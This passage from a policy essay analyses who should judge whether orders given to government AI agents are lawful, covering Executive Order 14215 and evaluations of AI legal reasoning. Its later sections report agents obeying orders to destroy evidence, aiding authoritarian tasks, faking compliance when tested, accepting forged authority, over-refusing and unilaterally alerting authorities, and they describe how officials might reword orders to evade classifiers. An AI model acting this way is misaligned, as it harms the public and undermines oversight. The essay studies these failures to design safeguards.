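In the power grid example, the agent always put the secretary's order in the right category. A real agent will sometimes get the law wrong, and the official who gave the order will often think it has done so. Whoever settles that disagreement decides how the three-level rule works in practice. The decision could fall to the AI system itself, the executive's lawyers, the company that developed the system, a court, or an office that works for the legislature.

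### Five possible classifiers

Only the AI system could examine every order before acting on it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect capable agents to find the applicable laws, keep up with changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. Having the system classify orders would be fast and cheap. But nobody elected the system or confirmed it to office, and its reading of a statute has no legal standing.

The executive's lawyers know the statutes and can see secret information, but they work for the person who wants the order carried out, which puts pressure on them to find it authorized. Jackson felt that pressure as attorney general in 1940, when Roosevelt wanted to send destroyers to Britain.

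A developer can classify orders only in advance, through training or contract terms, because it rarely sees the orders and almost never sees secret ones. It also has a commercial reason to please a large customer. The political scientist Andrew Hall writes in his newsletter, Free Systems, that the head of a leading AI company will always be able to get around a model's safeguards, so he wants restraints on such people that do not depend on the model.

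A court has the authority to settle the question, but federal courts decide only real disputes and don't give advice beforehand, so a judge usually sees an order after somebody has started to carry it out. Congress could create a special court to review orders first, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does for surveillance. But that court usually hears only from the government, and in 1952 an opposing side was needed to press the government on its lack of a statute.

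Congress also has offices that could classify orders. One of them, the Government Accountability Office, concluded in January 2020 that the White House budget office had broken the law by withholding military aid from Ukraine. Such an office has a reason to protect Congress's powers, which would help balance the executive's lawyers. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give the job of executing a law to an official it can remove. A legislative office could probably publish its classifications for AI agents to consult, but not force an agency to accept them.

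A government could divide the job of classifying orders among the AI agent, the executive's lawyers and the courts. The agent could clear routine orders and question the rest, the lawyers could answer, and a court could overrule them both. The agent would still have to decide whether to comply when the lawyers insist that an order is lawful and no court has ruled.

### Officials who already use the categories

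Officials outside the courts also classify presidential acts, as the lawyers in the 2006 surveillance dispute did, but sometimes they don't. In August 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that Congress could not regulate how the president interrogated enemy fighters captured in wartime. Their memorandum did not mention the steel case. The department withdrew it in 2004, after it had leaked.

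Rarrick's *Executive Review and the Youngstown Categories* (2018) adapted the categories to the related question of how far a president may act on his own view that a law is unconstitutional. Rarrick's first tier includes vetoes and pardons, which the Constitution plainly leaves to the president. The second includes refusing to enforce a law or to defend it in court. The third includes defying a court's decree.

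The second tier would be a problem for the three-level rule. Rarrick quotes a 1994 opinion in which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel treated it as uncontroversial that a president may sometimes decline to enforce a statute he considers unconstitutional. A president who considered a prohibition unconstitutional would tell his staff to ignore it, but an agent following the rule would refuse until a court had agreed with the president. Michael Stokes Paulsen, a law professor whom Rarrick criticizes, argues that even an adverse court decision does not bind the president, a theory that would leave courts unable to correct an agent that accepted it.

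### Executive Order 14215

President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), on 18 February 2025. Most of it concerns independent regulatory agencies, which he required to send their significant regulations to the White House for review. Under Section 7, which applies to the whole executive branch, the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general are "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". No employee may present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States without the president's permission or the attorney general's written permission.

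Trump's justification was that voters elect the president, so officials who use executive power should answer to him. This arrangement also has a practical benefit, since two agencies that read the same statute differently will treat people differently for no good reason.

The order does not directly bind AI agents, because it takes its definition of "employees" from section 2105 of title 5 of the US Code, which covers officers and individuals appointed to the civil service. But the people who configure and supervise an agency's AI systems are employees. A department head could tell them to write the attorney general's opinions into an agent's instructions, which would have almost the same effect as binding the agent directly.

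If a later order did bind AI agents, an agent could still classify most orders as before, because most come without an opinion from the attorney general. But once he had issued an opinion that an act was authorized, the agent would have to treat it as authorized, even if Congress had plainly forbidden it. He could also issue a general opinion that every order the president signs is lawful, and the agent's response would then no longer depend on Congress.

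Some parts of the rule would still apply under a narrower opinion. The attorney general's opinions control questions of law, so the agent could still check the facts they assume. If an opinion allowed a seizure after a company had failed to fill a compulsory order, the agent could report that nobody had placed one. It could also follow a court's injunction, because Trump directed officials to carry out his order "consistent with applicable law". The fixed limits on persecuting civilians or disabling elections would not depend on anyone's reading of a statute. If the agent still insisted on a written legal basis, a court or a later Congress would have a document to examine.

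This would be a much weaker protection than the three-level rule. A human employee bound by section 7 can still resign or refuse to break the law, but an agent that had to accept every opinion could do neither.

### How well do AI systems interpret legal language?

Federal judge Kevin Newsom has asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained" to help him decide cases. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers are stable. They asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 short insurance disputes, such as one over whether a navigation device counts as a car "accessory". They worded each question nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no", adding a negative or asking the model to agree with a statement.

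This produced 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. The model gave the same verdict all nine times in only nine of them. Three models gave one answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question. The best model, GPT-4, was more consistent than the totals suggest, giving the same verdict in at least seven of the nine versions for 125 disputes. Its answers predicted the majority view of a group of human readers 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always answering "covered."

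The results probably understate what current models can do. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and most of the others were small or had little training beyond predicting text. Purushothama and colleagues also took each model's verdict from the first word of its answer, so the models had no chance to reason first. Some of the wordings, such as asking a model whether it disagrees that someone is not covered, would confuse people too. But the test is worth repeating on any model a government plans to use, because if the verdict depends on wording, an official can keep rewording a forbidden order until the model classifies it as authorized.

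The human readers in this study were members of the public. Agreement with judges is harder to score because judges also disagree with each other. A classifier that had predicted the tariff ruling perfectly would still have contradicted three justices. It would be more useful to check the agent's probabilities against later rulings. If the probabilities are accurate, courts will strike down about 30 percent of the orders it rated 30 percent likely to be unlawful.

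*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that a judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes that one correct answer exists. Under a three-level rule, the same assumption could hide the doubt that matters most. An agent might apply the label "silent" both when it is sure that Congress never addressed an act and when it cannot tell whether an old statute covers it. The agent should instead report a probability for each category and identify the provisions that could change its classification.

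AI systems also invent legal authorities, and since 2023 courts have repeatedly punished lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot had made up. Newer models still make errors when they answer from memory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of factual questions on 41 topics, answered without searching. The model declined to answer less often than Claude Mythos 5, and so gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. This was not a legal test, and an agent with access to the statutes need not rely on memory. Ordinary software can check a quotation against the cited section, but it is harder to catch a real citation that does not support the agent's conclusion.

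### Do AI systems refuse unlawful orders?

An agent can understand a law and still break it. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), agents collected data from websites whose terms or technical settings prohibited it. When their instructions did not mention the law, they complied with the prohibitions less than 5 percent of the time. In *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), agents chose copyrighted works far less often when told to obey copyright law, but models with publicly available weights chose them much more often when told to dismiss legal constraints. People given the task without mention of copyright did about as badly as the proprietary models. When told to obey the law, they did better than every model.

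Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* that writing a rule into an agent's permanent instructions was not enough to make it comply. Compliance with a regulation differed by 46 percentage points across 12 models under identical conditions, and pressure from managers caused large failures. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply. A government agency would therefore have to test the specific model it planned to use, with a simulated superior demanding results.

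*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested how AI agents respond to such a superior in a private company. In ten runs per model, a chief executive told the agent to destroy evidence of crimes. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always obeyed, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and Grok-4 refused half the time. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused, as did two Claude models. One of the two, Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities, which the three-level rule would not normally allow.

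Destroying evidence is plainly illegal, so this experiment mostly tested willingness to refuse. Two other studies used scenarios closer to abuses of government power. *The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) gave five leading models 138 requests modeled on the methods of authoritarian rulers, such as identifying protest organizers by facial recognition. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 percent.

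Hall then asked for small programming jobs on software with an obviously authoritarian purpose, and nearly every model did nearly every job. For example, GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. This is a serious weakness for any rule that depends on classifying orders. An agency may divide an unlawful program into hundreds of routine tasks, and an agent that checks only its own task against the statute will find nothing wrong.

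Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, studied requests for help with gaining or removing power. They tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, and measured how often each refused:

| Request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Take power from one person | 13.8% |
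| Take power from a whole society | 41.3% |

The models refused more often when the setting was government. They also refused more when the user was an AI agent, which matters if agencies let one agent give orders to another. Still, they helped with more than half of the attempts to take power from a society. Martorell and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning, so the models might do better in normal use. The researchers also left out how the user meant to take power, so a refusal shows caution about the goal but is weak evidence of whether the model would notice an unlawful method.

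Models can also err by deferring too readily. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that they refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that widely used models are less likely to criticize governments that restrict free expression. An agent with these tendencies might treat any official-looking rule as authorization, including a decree issued under a law like Germany's Enabling Act.

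None of these studies varied what a legislature had done while keeping the order the same, so they do not measure whether a model could follow the three-level rule. A researcher could turn the power grid example into such a test by giving the agent one order and three versions of the statute. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski and Ibrahim, 2025) offers a useful way to score it. The benchmark gives agents ordinary requests that they could fulfill lawfully or unlawfully under EU law, and compares each action with a checklist that cites the legislation.

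Good test results would still not guarantee good behavior in actual use. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent learns to appear lawful during tests and behaves differently when oversight weakens. Anthropic also cautions that a model may act differently if it recognizes an evaluation. Another problem is that developers can train models on published tests. According to Free Systems, Anthropic now uses Hall's scenarios to train and evaluate Claude, and Hall wants future scenarios kept secret so that developers can't train on them.

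### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if forbidden orders are rare. In an invented example, an agency gives its agents 1,000 orders, of which 20 are forbidden. One classifier catches 90 percent of the forbidden orders and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. A better one catches 99 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent.

| | 90% caught, 10% wrongly flagged | 99% caught, 1% wrongly flagged |
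|---|---|---|
| Forbidden orders flagged | 18 | 19.8 |
| Other orders flagged | 98 | 9.8 |
| All flags | 116 | 29.6 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 67% |

An agent that used the first classifier and declined every order it flagged would be wrong about five times out of six. Officials would soon ignore its objections or demand a different system. Under the threshold formula, declining a flagged order makes sense only if carrying out an unlawful order would do more than about 5.4 times as much harm as declining a lawful one.

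The second classifier does better almost entirely because it wrongly flags fewer orders. If the first classifier caught 99 percent of forbidden orders but still wrongly flagged 10 percent of the rest, only 17 percent of its flags would be right. If it still caught 90 percent but wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the rest, 65 percent would be right. Developers who train an agent to be more suspicious could therefore make its refusals less likely to be right.

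The first classifier is much better at clearing orders. Only two of the 884 it clears are forbidden. An agency could let the agent carry out the 884 orders and send the other 116 to a human lawyer. If the lawyer also catches 90 percent of forbidden orders and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest, and the lawyer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, about 26 flags remain and 62 percent of them are correct. But the lawyer would also clear about two forbidden orders that the agent had flagged.

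A flag is also more likely to be right when the executive often breaks the law. If 200 of the 1,000 orders were forbidden, 69 percent of the first classifier's flags would be right. But an agent would be making a highly political judgment if it estimated how lawless its own government was. It would be safer for the agent to adjust its estimate only when courts had ruled against similar orders.

These calculations assume that officials do not try to fool the classifier. An official who knows an order is forbidden has a strong incentive to learn which wording the classifier will miss, so the catch rate for deliberate abuses may be far below 90 percent.

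### Forged or selective law

An official who cannot change the law could still mislead the agent about it by pasting in an invented statute, a forged court order or a legal opinion that the attorney general never signed. In about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authority it could not verify.

The agent's best defense against forged legal documents is to get the law from official publishers and court records and ignore copies supplied by the person giving the order. It should confirm an unpublished opinion with the attorney general's office through a channel the person giving the order does not control. These checks will stop crude forgeries unless the agency has tampered with the agent's connection to those sources.

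Omissions are harder to detect. A secretary of energy could quote section 202(c) accurately but leave out the appeals court's ruling on the Campbell plant. A second agent, told to look only for laws and rulings against the order, would probably find the ruling. Neither agent could find a secret opinion or check a classified factual claim. For those cases, the agency would need a human reviewer who has a security clearance and does not report to the official.

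### Many copies of one model

If a thousand officials read a vague statute, some will notice a problem that the others miss, but a thousand copies of one model may all miss it. If five independent reviewers each classify an order correctly 90 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 99 percent of the time. A majority vote among five equally accurate copies that make identical mistakes will still be right only 90 percent of the time.

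Using models from different developers can help, but only with errors the models do not share. Martorell and colleagues put their requests in eight languages and found that each model refused much more in some languages than in others. The pattern differed from model to model, so the differences largely cancelled out on average. Biases about nationality did not cancel out, because American and Chinese models alike were somewhat more willing to help users from other countries take power from Americans than the reverse. A panel of models would therefore reduce the language errors but have almost no effect on the nationality biases.

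A model may also grade copies of itself too leniently. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5.1 to grade examples of unacceptable behavior, it scored them 0.1 points higher out of 10 if told that Claude had produced them. The difference is small, but it is another reason to have people review a sample of the orders that the agents clear.

If the copies instead make different mistakes, an official can keep asking until one approves a forbidden order. If each copy has an independent 10 percent chance of approving it, an official who tries ten copies has about a 65 percent chance of getting an approval. The agency should therefore record each refusal and apply it to every copy until a reviewer resolves it. The same system could send a court's correction to all the copies at once, which is much faster than retraining a thousand officials.

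### Acts that finish before a court can rule

The appeals court ruled on the Campbell plant almost 16 months after the first order. Rarrick notes that an unconstitutional law can stand for years, and sometimes decades, before the Supreme Court strikes it down. AI agents make the problem worse because they act faster, and people may have nobody to sue afterwards, as in the example of the AI-run prison.

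If Congress had not clearly authorized an irreversible act, the agent might have to give notice and then wait 72 hours, so that people had time to object. The delay would achieve very little without the notice. The steel companies could go to court so quickly in 1952 only because Truman had announced the seizure. If an order were secret, the agent could notify a cleared judge or congressional committee, provided Congress had set up a procedure for this.

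In a real emergency, a 72-hour wait could kill people. The agent could start with the parts of the order that officials can reverse, and a named official could waive the delay in writing for a few hours at a time. A dishonest official would also sign the waiver, but he would have to keep renewing it, and each waiver would be evidence against him. The executive could also turn off the delay unless a statute required it, and the president could veto such a statute.
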